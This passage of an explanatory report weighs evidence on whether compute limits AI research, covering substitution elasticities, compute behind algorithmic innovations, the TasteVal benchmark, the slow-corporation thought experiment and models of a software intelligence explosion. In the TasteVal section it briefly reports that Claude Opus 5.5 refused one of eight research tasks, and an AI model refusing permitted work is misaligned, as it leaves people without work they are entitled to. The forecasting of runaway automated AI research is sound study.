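Algorithmic progress is another reason to expect a figure nearer 1. If better algorithms let a laboratory run the same experiment with fewer FLOP, the price of the experiment falls faster than the price of chips. If algorithms also became twice as efficient in the example above, compute, measured by what it can do, would be four times cheaper. The laboratory would have twelve times as much of it per researcher, so σ would be log 12 / log 4, or about 1.8. When a reader raised this point, the two economists agreed that they had understated how quickly compute was getting cheaper. The correction doesn't change the experiments version, where efficiency gains cancel out, but they accepted that a laboratory could stop enlarging its models and run ever cheaper tests at a fixed level of capability.

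### The fixed ratio of research to training compute

The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute is a bigger problem for the experiments version. If the ratio is constant, so is the number of near-frontier experiments, which is one of the two inputs whose substitution the regression is supposed to measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result.

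The regression is also partly circular, because research compute and training compute differ only by a factor of three, so log(T) appears on both sides. Once log(T) cancels, the estimate of σ depends only on how headcount moved with relative prices at a given level of training compute. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation in compute per researcher, but much of that fit comes from using training compute to predict a multiple of itself.

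The main statistical argument for preferring the experiments version rests on what happens when training compute is added to the regression. Whitfill and Wu reason that if raw compute were the right input, the estimated σ should not change, yet it falls from 2.58 to about zero. But training compute is built into the outcome, and adding such a variable can change the other estimates even when the original equation was correct, which weakens the argument. They conceded to readers that it was far from airtight, though at the time they still leaned toward the experiments version.

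The panel's ratio of research to training compute is probably wrong as well. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to things other than final training runs. That is nine units for every unit of training compute, 27 times the ratio in the panel. The press report probably counted some spending on experiments as training. One reader calculated that Whitfill and Wu's method implied OpenAI spent about $30 million on research compute across 2023 and 2024, when the company had spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone.

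They replied that a constant error does not affect the estimates. If true research compute is always 27 times the figure in the panel, the points on the graph all move up by the same amount and the slope stays the same. This is correct, and it also holds when the ratio differs between companies, because each company has its own constant. The error distorts the estimates only if the ratio changed over time.

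The ratio of research compute to the size of training runs may well have changed. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen significantly over ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI compute. A single laboratory could have avoided this decline by raising its budget, so the global figure doesn't show what happened at OpenAI or DeepMind. Suppose that in the earlier example research compute had grown only threefold while training runs grew sixfold. The raw-compute estimate would be log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6. Experiments would have tripled in price while their number per researcher halved, which gives log 2 / log 3, or about 0.6. A falling ratio therefore moves both estimates toward 1, and part of the gap between them may come from assuming that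 the ratio stayed constant.

### Wages, prices and the cheapest mix

The wage figures are a smaller problem. They come from financial statements for 13 of the 27 observations, covering DeepMind through 2023 and OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu looked up salaries for mid-level research scientists and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. An error in that percentage wouldn't matter if it stayed constant, but competition for AI researchers has probably changed how companies pay them. The two versions differ in the same way in the DeepMind results, which rest on the best wage data, and in simulations that add random errors to all the variables. The simulations raise the standard errors to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for experiments, which is still too small to explain the difference between the two estimates.

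Prices could also be responding to the laboratories' own decisions. If a few companies suddenly want more chips, rental prices rise along with compute per researcher, and the estimated slope comes out too low. If new tools make researchers more productive, both their wages and the amount of compute each can use could rise, and the slope comes out too high. Whitfill and Wu try to avoid this by predicting what each company pays from the general wage for skilled workers in its location, which a single AI company has little influence on. The results hardly change, as the last row of the table shows. But in the experiments version, local wages are only a borderline predictor of the price ratio, with an F-statistic of 9.9, just under the 10 that economists usually want.

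The method also assumes that laboratories bought the cheapest mix of researchers and compute, which one reader doubted. The reader guessed that Anthropic would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its chips, even though it spends more on chips. On the reader's figures, the ratio of its chip spending to its researcher spending was nine times what those gains would justify. Whitfill replied that the best available data, on OpenAI in 2024, showed $700 million of salaries against $1 billion of research compute, which would reduce that factor to less than four. But he accepted the general point. A company doubling its staff every year can't hire good people instantly at the going wage, and large buyers of chips may get discounts that rental prices don't show. If those frictions grew with the industry, the regression would wrongly attribute their effects to the nature of research.

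That is a lot to estimate from 27 observations in which nearly everything trends upward together. The raw-compute estimate is the more credible measurement because it relies less on the invented ratio. But a longer panel of the same kind could not show whether raw compute is the right input.

### Elasticities borrowed from factories

Before Whitfill and Wu's paper, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, a σ of 0.7 means that unlimited labour can raise output only five- or sixfold if capital stays fixed. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of labour markets in developing economies, cites a range of 0.5–0.7 from the 2021 version of Oberfield and Raval's work and notes that it concerns traditional capital, not AI. Davidson reports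 that economists' estimates more generally correspond to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would limit output to between 2 and 100 times its current level.

Davidson thinks substitution is easier in AI research than in a factory. A washing-machine manufacturer cannot learn much by making a tiny washing machine, but an AI laboratory can run smaller experiments, design them better and stop unpromising ones early. It also has several routes to progress. If large training experiments need too much compute, researchers can look for better data or better ways of using an existing model, and they will turn to whichever route needs the least.

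Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods. Davidson cites a hypothesis from the economist Charles Jones that firms need time to invent production methods suited to a new mix of inputs. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't do much with the extra workers at first, but after some years it may have reorganised around them. Davidson suggests that AI researchers who think quickly could reorganise a laboratory within days or weeks, so the higher long-run σ would apply almost from the start.

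Studies of factories also measure what happens when firms add workers, not when the workers get smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that better researchers could speed up progress a lot without more chips.

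Another of Davidson's arguments is weaker. He finds it implausible that unlimited, extremely capable researchers would speed up progress less than tenfold with today's compute, and therefore rejects any σ below about 0.77. But σ and the maximum speed-up express the same thing, so this argument restates an intuition about σ instead of supporting it. Davidson recognises that a sceptic could accept the low maximum.

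The history of the field gives a stronger reason not to apply the manufacturing figure to raw compute. By one rough estimate, experiment compute has grown about a hundred-million-fold since 2012, while frontier AI research labour has grown a thousand- to ten-thousand-fold. If σ had been 0.7 throughout, and compute and labour matter equally today, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that 1% more researchers would have raised research effort by only about 0.01%. It is hard to believe that researchers contributed so little in the year of AlexNet. With σ at 0.7, companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but that share rose.

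Neither objection applies to near-frontier experiments, because their number has not grown by orders of magnitude. So if compute and researchers are strong complements, it is probably because experiments have to grow with the models, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version.

Davidson replies to this version that if near-frontier experiments had been a hard limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed as they became scarcer, and it did not. This is reasonable evidence against a σ of zero, but weaker evidence against 0.5 or 0.7, because the number of these experiments fell much less than compute rose, and individual laboratories may have avoided the fall.

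Davidson thought the strongest argument against the experiments version was probably a thought experiment from one of his readers. A company with all of OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one, would surely make much slower progress. A company whose staff think ten times faster should therefore make much quicker progress, unless today's researchers happen to be exactly at the point where further ability stops helping. A defender could reply that laboratories are eager for both chips and researchers, which suggests that they are near the point where the two are in balance.

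Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an Epoch AI essay, that some experiments have to finish before anyone can design the next ones. Even infinitely many excellent researchers therefore could not make infinite progress in five minutes. σ does not capture this limit. Standard models leave it out, so they can exaggerate what a sudden increase in labour would achieve, even if researchers and compute are good substitutes over a year.

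### How much of research is compute?

The effect of extra researchers depends on the weight given to compute as well as on σ, and estimates of that weight differ just as widely. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model AI progress as

output = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

where K is the computing capacity of the United States, L is the number of American computer scientists and systems analysts, and A is research productivity. This is the Cobb–Douglas form, so σ is 1 by assumption.

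The exponents come from official statistics rather than the history of AI. In a competitive market, an input's exponent equals its share of spending. Employees' pay makes up about 80% of value added in the American industry for scientific research and development services. Douglas and Verstyuk treat the remaining 20% as compute and call 0.2 an upper bound on compute's exponent.

With these exponents, the model explains why the number of AI papers and patents doubled only about every ten years while computing capacity doubled about every two. If labour stays fixed, five doublings of compute double output, since 2^(5 × 0.2) = 2. The model fits the performance of AI systems less well. Scores on AI benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the number of papers. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing rose, and point out that Nvidia's revenue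 grew from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

The 20% share is a poor guide to current AI laboratories because it describes research firms of all kinds, most of which do not rent thousands of chips. Ho and Whitfill apply the same theory to data on AI companies and estimate compute's share of research spending at 0.59 to 0.75, with a central value of 0.67. OpenAI reportedly spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, which gives a share of 0.59. If its research compute cost closer to the $5 billion that Denain and Wu estimate for all research and development, the share would be closer to 0.88, although the salary figure may leave out payment in stock.

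These differences in labour's share matter even if σ is exactly 1. Ten times as many researchers with the same compute would raise research effort 6.3-fold if labour's share is 0.8, but only about 2.1-fold if it is a third. In Ho and Whitfill's calculations, the lower share alone reverses the central forecast of whether automated research would keep accelerating.

The spending shares also offer a rough check on σ. If σ were 1, compute's share of spending would stay constant however cheap chips became. A laboratory that spends two thirds of its research money on compute has clearly moved away from the pattern of ordinary research firms, and it did so while compute was getting cheaper. A σ above 1 for raw compute would produce this shift, but so would a σ below 1 for experiments that keep getting more expensive. The check therefore has the same ambiguity as the regression.

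### Newer evidence, and what would settle the question

Papers from 2026 discuss the problem but don't produce a better estimate. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive and say it is unclear whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence mixed and ask for more data. Tadepalli models how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves experiment compute to future work.

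Newer spending figures could extend the panel. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But these totals include the cost of serving customers, and headcount no longer measures research labour. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI systems did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. To repeat Whitfill and Wu's regression with the newer figures, economists would need to know how much inference compute each company devotes to research, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that.

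An experiment would avoid most of these problems. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying both labour and compute across teams within a company, and using AI labour instead of human labour to reduce the cost. But testing whether innovations work at frontier scale requires frontier amounts of compute, which few organisations have. A short experiment might also miss the gains from a team reorganising around its new budget.

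The cheapest proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both. The last question is needed because doubling everything may not double progress. But the effect of doubling one input differs little between plausible values of σ. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 47% if it is 2.58, and few managers could guess that precisely. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the two cases much better, because effort would be 1.8 times as high if σ is 0.5 and 4.6 times as high if it is 2.58, but managers would have to imagine a laboratory unlike any they have run.

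## How much compute it takes to find a better algorithm

Company spending records don't show how far researchers can replace experiment compute. Individual discoveries are more direct evidence, because researchers publish how they tested their ideas and often how much compute the tests took. A recent benchmark also measures how much compute a better choice of experiments saves.

### From a small run to a large one

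Laboratories usually test a new idea on small models first, training them with and without the change. If the change helps, they repeat the comparison at several larger sizes, fit a scaling curve to each set of results and extrapolate both curves to the size they plan to train. They then test the most promising ideas in a large confirming run. OpenAI staff who worked on GPT-4.5 recalled "a number of very large de-risking runs", according to transcript excerpts in *GPT 4.5*.

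If a developer enlarges the network and the training text in proportion, compute grows with the square of the network's size, so small runs use far less compute than large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Small-Scale Experiments* that one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. How much compute research needs therefore depends largely on how far researchers can trust the small runs.

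Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Optimisers are a well-measured example. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimisers with AdamW, the usual choice. The best were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found the same problem with optimisers that use the direction of each adjustment but not its size. They could beat AdamW on small models trained in large batches, but lost this advantage at 720 million parameters.

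Some reported gains were not real, because papers had often compared a new method with a badly tuned old one. Several papers claimed that their optimisers doubled training speed. Wen and colleagues took an AdamW recipe that many of these papers used as a baseline and made it up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model by changing only the learning rate. They also found that the ranking of two optimisers could reverse late in a run, so a researcher who stops early to save compute may pick the wrong one.

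Poor tuning can also make small experiments look less useful than they are. Lourie and colleagues trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters with randomly chosen settings and tried to predict the loss of larger ones. They saw no scaling curve with 4 settings per size, one that extrapolated poorly with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them: 7.9% of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

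The team then used the method to test whether a Transformer should normalise its internal values before or after each processing step, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Normalising before the step worked better, which matches today's standard practice. By the team's figures, the whole comparison took about as much compute as five training runs with a billion parameters each.

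The result was less clear far beyond the sizes tested. The older design eventually overtook the newer one when the team allowed each design its own minimum loss, but not when they assumed both shared the same minimum. Small runs provide little information about this minimum because their loss curves have barely started to flatten. Unlike researchers with a new idea, the team also knew the accepted answer in advance.

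Choosing training data is a different problem, because two models with the same loss may have different abilities if they learned from different text. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 text collections at sizes up to a billion parameters. For about 80% of the pairs of collections, the one that did better at 150 million parameters also did better at a billion. The smaller runs take roughly 2% of the compute, so they are an efficient way to choose, although guessing would be right half the time. Eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

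The compute needed also depends on the test. Magnusson and colleagues could predict the winner on one easy science test with 100,000 times less compute than the target runs, but could barely predict it on another test. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that models score no better than chance on some tests until their training compute is large. A small run cannot show whether an idea helps on those tests.

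Small tests can reject good ideas. Epoch AI suggests that training on human feedback and training models to reason would probably have been a waste of time on models the size of GPT-2, though both later became very important. Researchers could have had these ideas early, but they needed larger models to test them. A laboratory that drops whatever fails at small scale saves compute but misses methods that work only on larger models.

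### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations. Barnett chose methods that the developers of leading open models had used or cited as an inspiration, drawing on the technical reports for Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and three of their predecessors. For each method, Barnett added up the compute for every model trained in the paper that introduced it, including the comparison runs.

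| Innovation | Year | Compute used in the original paper (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rotary position encoding | 2021 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design | 2024 | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ |

Judging by the Transformer, finding an algorithm can take far less compute than exploiting it. A single H100 running at its full rated speed could perform all the computation in the original 2017 paper in about 11 hours. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the design was already reducing the compute needed for notable models by a factor of about 77 that year.

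Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of FLOP. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors did not have to train a full model to check that the results were as good. Some still needed many chips at once. Tests of one method for splitting a model across chips used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

Among the other 27, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Hardware speed grew 2.1-fold a year, but computation per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold, so researchers were also spending more money on experiments. The compute used in these experiments still grew more slowly than training compute, which grew four- to fivefold a year. If every useful experiment had to keep pace with the largest models, the two should have grown together. This counts somewhat against the strictest form of the near-frontier view, though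 the papers may leave out the later, larger tests.

Barnett also found that a limit set at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have allowed about half of the innovations, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

However, most of the innovations that fit under these limits are older. Seven of the eight from 2024 used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP, at least 50 times the median for the full list. Barnett expects that, if the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s and, excluding those with negligible requirements, 10²⁴ FLOP. A limit could therefore block most new innovations even if it would have allowed half of the past ones.

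Even for old innovations, the totals measure how much compute researchers used, which could be more or less than they needed. The totals may be too low because they exclude failed ideas, earlier work that each discovery built on, and later papers that confirmed it at larger scale. They may be too high because researchers had little reason to save compute. With less of it, they might have run smaller tests, stopped bad ones sooner or worked on different problems. Barnett also covers only the initial training of language models, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish most of their methods.

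### Better choices of experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much compute a researcher can save by choosing experiments well. It has eight open-ended tasks on subjects such as selecting training text and making models resist hostile prompts. A "Researcher" describes an experiment in words, and a "Coder", which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it on one H100 and reports back. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours of chip time. Because every Researcher has the same Coder, differences in the results should come mainly from how well the Researchers choose and interpret experiments.

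Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to play the Researcher without AI help. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. If that expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. If a model ends below the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score. The final-score column below is scaled so that the best expert scores 1 and a deliberately weak solution scores 0.

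| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| Best human expert | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the best expert. For the leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that. Final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no clear acceleration. The newest models reach an expert's result much sooner, but they don't get much further in the full 40 hours. The intervals are wide because results vary greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one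 of the eight.

In the formula for research effort, this kind of skill multiplies experiment compute, K, whereas hiring more researchers raises labour, L. If compute and labour are complements, fixed compute sets a ceiling on research effort, and better choices raise it. With equal weights and σ at 0.5, making each unit of compute worth 2.3 units would raise the ceiling from 2 to 4.6. Skill acts as a multiplier on compute partly by definition, as with effective compute, because Jaffe and Sherburn express it that way. But they also checked whether the multiplier depends on the budget, and for Opus 5.5 it stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 for any budget from 10 to 40 hours.

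More thinking also seems to save experiments, which would let a laboratory use inference compute in place of some experiment compute. Claude Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to predict results and to set conditions for abandoning a run. Its efficiency rose by another factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost, although the interval (0.86 to 2.18) is also consistent with no improvement.

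The models won without inventing new methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so the benchmark mostly compares skill at combining and adjusting known methods. The strongest experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was real. They first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any smaller gain, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

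The eight tasks leave out several parts of research at a large laboratory:

- The Researcher never decides which problem is worth solving. Anthropic has a separate benchmark for something closer to this, with 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, but it scores models against experts' preferences, and human researchers agree with its answers only about 77% of the time.
- Every task comes with a quick, reliable score. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld it, and the multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the score, so the second figure may be unfair to the model, and with so few tasks the drop could be chance.
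- Everything happens on one chip, so nobody has to predict whether a small result will hold in a much larger run. That is the step at which so many ideas fail.
- Experiments run one after another. A multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same chip, which may differ from finishing in the same time with half the chips.

These gaps make it unsafe to assume that Opus 5.5 would save a frontier laboratory more than half its experiment compute. The comparison is also biased in the other direction, because an average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert. But TasteVal is good evidence for the narrower claim that, with the chip and the programmer held fixed, the compute needed for a given result depends heavily on who chooses the experiments.

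### The slow corporation

An AI company might soon have researchers that are faster, more numerous and better at choosing experiments. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland try to estimate how much this would help by first imagining the reverse. They develop the thought experiment that Davidson found persuasive, about a company whose staff think more slowly, and compare three companies with the same total compute.

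| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | nobody above today's median | like a current leading company | all world-class |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip time | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

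NormalCorp represents an AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI systems have taken over its research. These systems think 50 times faster than people, so they do 50 years of work in one year. SlowCorp works at one-fiftieth of NormalCorp's speed.

Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. If SlowCorp's smaller supply of labour slows research tenfold, they argue, a similar-sized increase at AutomatedCorp should speed it up at least tenfold, and their best guess is about 20-fold. Anyone who expects little speedup at AutomatedCorp should explain why research would be so much more sensitive to losing labour than to gaining it.

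AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, while SlowCorp has a fifth as many. These changes are deliberately uneven because extra workers get in each other's way. Under the diminishing returns that Greenblatt and Lifland assume, each change has about a threefold effect.

One objection is that a week is too short to train the largest models. Developers usually take months, and they can't finish in days just by using 50 times as many chips, because the chips would spend too long exchanging data. SlowCorp might fail for this reason alone, in which case we would learn nothing about labour from its failure. Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to ignore such limits, but some found that hard to do. One reader suggested giving all three companies 50 years and 200,000 chips, with SlowCorp's staff working a single four-hour session each year so that experiments could run between sessions.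 The reader expected this SlowCorp to achieve much more than the original, though still far less than AutomatedCorp. This version seems better because the companies differ only in their labour.

Another reader objected that today's methods suit today's ratio of researchers to chips. SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s for each employee, and nobody knows how to use that many. A company that had always worked with this ratio would have automated its routine tests and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps by much less than a factor of ten. AutomatedCorp would have decades of working time to adapt to its own ratio, so the fair comparison is with a SlowCorp that has also adapted. Few people have any intuition about how such a company would perform, which makes the argument much weaker.

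The argument also assumes that losing labour slows research about as much as gaining labour speeds it up, which is false if labour and compute are complements. If the two have equal weights and σ is 0.5, a tenfold cut in labour reduces research effort 5.5-fold, while a tenfold increase raises it only 1.8-fold. With σ at 1, the reduction and the increase are both 3.2-fold. So if current laboratories have about the right balance of researchers and chips, someone could consistently believe that SlowCorp would be much slower and AutomatedCorp only a little faster.

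Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that the present balance between researchers and compute is special. They imagine aliens who have as many chips as we do but think 50 times more slowly. The aliens could also conclude that faster thinking would hardly help, but they would be wrong, because thinking at our speed would be like going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland also point out that research compute has grown enormously since AlexNet without becoming useless for lack of researchers. Companies try to balance their spending, but no salary can buy an employee who thinks 50 times faster, so we can learn little from current spending about what that speed would be worth.

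The growth in compute is a weaker reply if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. Defenders of the slow-corporation argument answer that AutomatedCorp could plan for a smaller training run, for example of 10²⁵ FLOP, and test many ideas close to that size. By their reckoning, it would give up about three orders of magnitude in training compute, or a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The loss would be three years at Ho's best guess of tenfold progress a year, and more than six at threefold. A company that really did research 20 times faster could make up the loss within months.

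According to Epoch AI, OpenAI developed GPT-5 from a smaller model than GPT-4.5 because post-training one that large would have taken too much time or experiment compute. But some ideas, such as reasoning training, stop working when the model is too small, and nobody knows how large a model the next such idea will need.

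## What happens when AI does the research and compute stays fixed

In the slow-corporation thought experiment, AutomatedCorp gets all its extra workers at once, but a real laboratory would get many of them through its own discoveries. Once AI systems can do researchers' work, each gain in algorithmic efficiency lets a laboratory run more AI systems on the same chips, and the larger workforce can find the next gain sooner. If this loop keeps accelerating without new chips or human staff, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

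Progress may not keep accelerating when AI does the research and compute stays fixed. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and a growing workforce of AI researchers may run short of compute for its experiments.

### The law of motion

Economists describe the loop with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technological progress in general. In the version that Whitfill and Wu use, algorithmic efficiency A improves at the rate

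dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and F is research effort, the CES combination of experiment compute K and labour L. The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for overlap between people working at the same time. If λ is 0.5, quadrupling research effort only doubles the rate of progress.

The exponent φ captures how past progress affects the next discovery. Its meaning is clearer after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

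growth rate of A = θ × A^(φ − 1) × F^λ

If φ is 1, a constant research effort improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage shrinks as algorithms improve. For example, AI researchers can remove duplicated text from their training data only once, and then they have to find a harder improvement. If φ is above 1, the percentage grows as algorithms improve.

With inference compute fixed, the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run is proportional to A. The AI researchers eventually far outnumber the human staff, so L grows roughly in proportion to A while K stays the same. The effect on F depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour.

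When σ is above 1, plentiful labour can replace compute, and F eventually grows in proportion to A. A's growth rate is then proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1), which rises over time if φ + λ is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, F equals K^γ × L^(1 − γ), so it grows only as A^(1 − γ), and A's growth rate rises only if φ + (1 − γ)λ is above 1. When σ is below 1, F approaches a ceiling set by K. Once F has almost stopped growing, A's growth rate changes only through the factor A^(φ − 1), so it keeps rising only if φ is above 1.

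For φ below 1, economists usually combine the two exponents into the returns to research, r = λ/(1 − φ). Here r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

| Elasticity σ | Research effort as AI labour grows | Condition for an explosion | Same condition in terms of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | grows in proportion to A | φ + λ > 1 | r > 1 |
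| Exactly 1 | grows as A^(1 − γ) | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | r > 1/(1 − γ) |
| Below 1 | approaches a ceiling | φ > 1 | impossible if φ is below 1 |

The middle row is demanding if compute matters a lot. With a weight of two thirds on compute, r has to exceed 3.

An explosion can start slowly. Suppose σ is above 1, φ is 0.5 and r is 1.2. Each doubling of A then takes about 7% less time than the one before. After ten doublings, A has grown a thousandfold, and the next doubling takes half as long as the first. If r is 0.8 instead, that doubling takes twice as long as the first. With r at 1.2, A would reach infinity after about 15 times the length of the first doubling. Real algorithms must reach some limit before then, so the equation can only describe the period before that limit.

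### Why complements make an explosion unlikely

If φ were above 1, a constant team of human researchers would make ever faster progress without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep improving at a steady rate. AI looks similar, since the leading laboratories have been expanding their staff two- to threefold a year.

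Even if compute and labour are complements, progress can accelerate greatly for a time. While AI labour grows in proportion to A, progress accelerates as long as φ + λs is above 1, where s is the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1%. With equal weights and equal amounts of compute and labour, s starts at 0.5, so progress accelerates only if r is above 2. Once labour has grown a hundredfold, s is 0.28 if σ is 0.83, and r has to be above about 3.6. If σ is 0.5, s is 0.01 and r has to be above 100. So if σ is slightly below 1, several years' worth of progress might happen in a short time before the shortage of compute ends the acceleration, but if σ is 0.5, the acceleration would end almost immediately.

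These conditions assume that an experiment always needs the same number of FLOP. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) argues that better algorithms reduce the FLOP an experiment needs. If so, A multiplies compute as well as labour. Doubling both inputs of a CES function doubles its output, so F would grow in proportion to A whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion would be r > 1 even if compute and labour are complements.

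That changes the result completely, but it assumes that training and inference efficiency improve together. Most experiments involve training, while AI researchers run on inference compute. If compute and labour are complements, research effort can grow only as fast as the slower of the two, so the returns have to be high enough for both. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that software progress may do little to reduce the compute needed for experiments, in which case the simple condition overstates the chance of an explosion.

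The argument also fails if researchers need near-frontier experiments, unless the laboratory holds its best model's capability constant and steadily reduces the compute needed to train and run it. The number of AI researchers would then explode, though each would be no more capable, and the laboratory could later use them to develop a better model.

### Estimates of the returns to research

The quickest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use the chess engine Stockfish to show how inaccurate this can be. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year, and the number of tests its developers ran each day grew 23% a year, which gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted the full equation to 255 changes in the engine's rating, they got 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

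The results differ because progress in the equation comes from accumulated research. In a fairly young project, this total can grow much faster than the daily effort, so dividing the two growth rates overstates the effect of each extra test. The fitted value of φ was 0.52, far enough below 1 that an explosion from constant effort is very unlikely in chess.

The data on Stockfish are unusually good, but even this estimate of r is less certain than its standard error suggests. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho convert rating points into efficiency at a fixed rate, equivalent to about 99 points per doubling of compute. Hippke's experiment with Stockfish 3 gave an average of 63 points. Using 63 would raise r to about 1.3, but the two figures come from different kinds of matches, so this shows only how sensitive the estimate is to the conversion rate.

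The Stockfish study also measures research input by the number of tests, which is closer to experiment compute than to labour. Its r of 0.83 is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a laboratory had many more researchers but could run no more tests.

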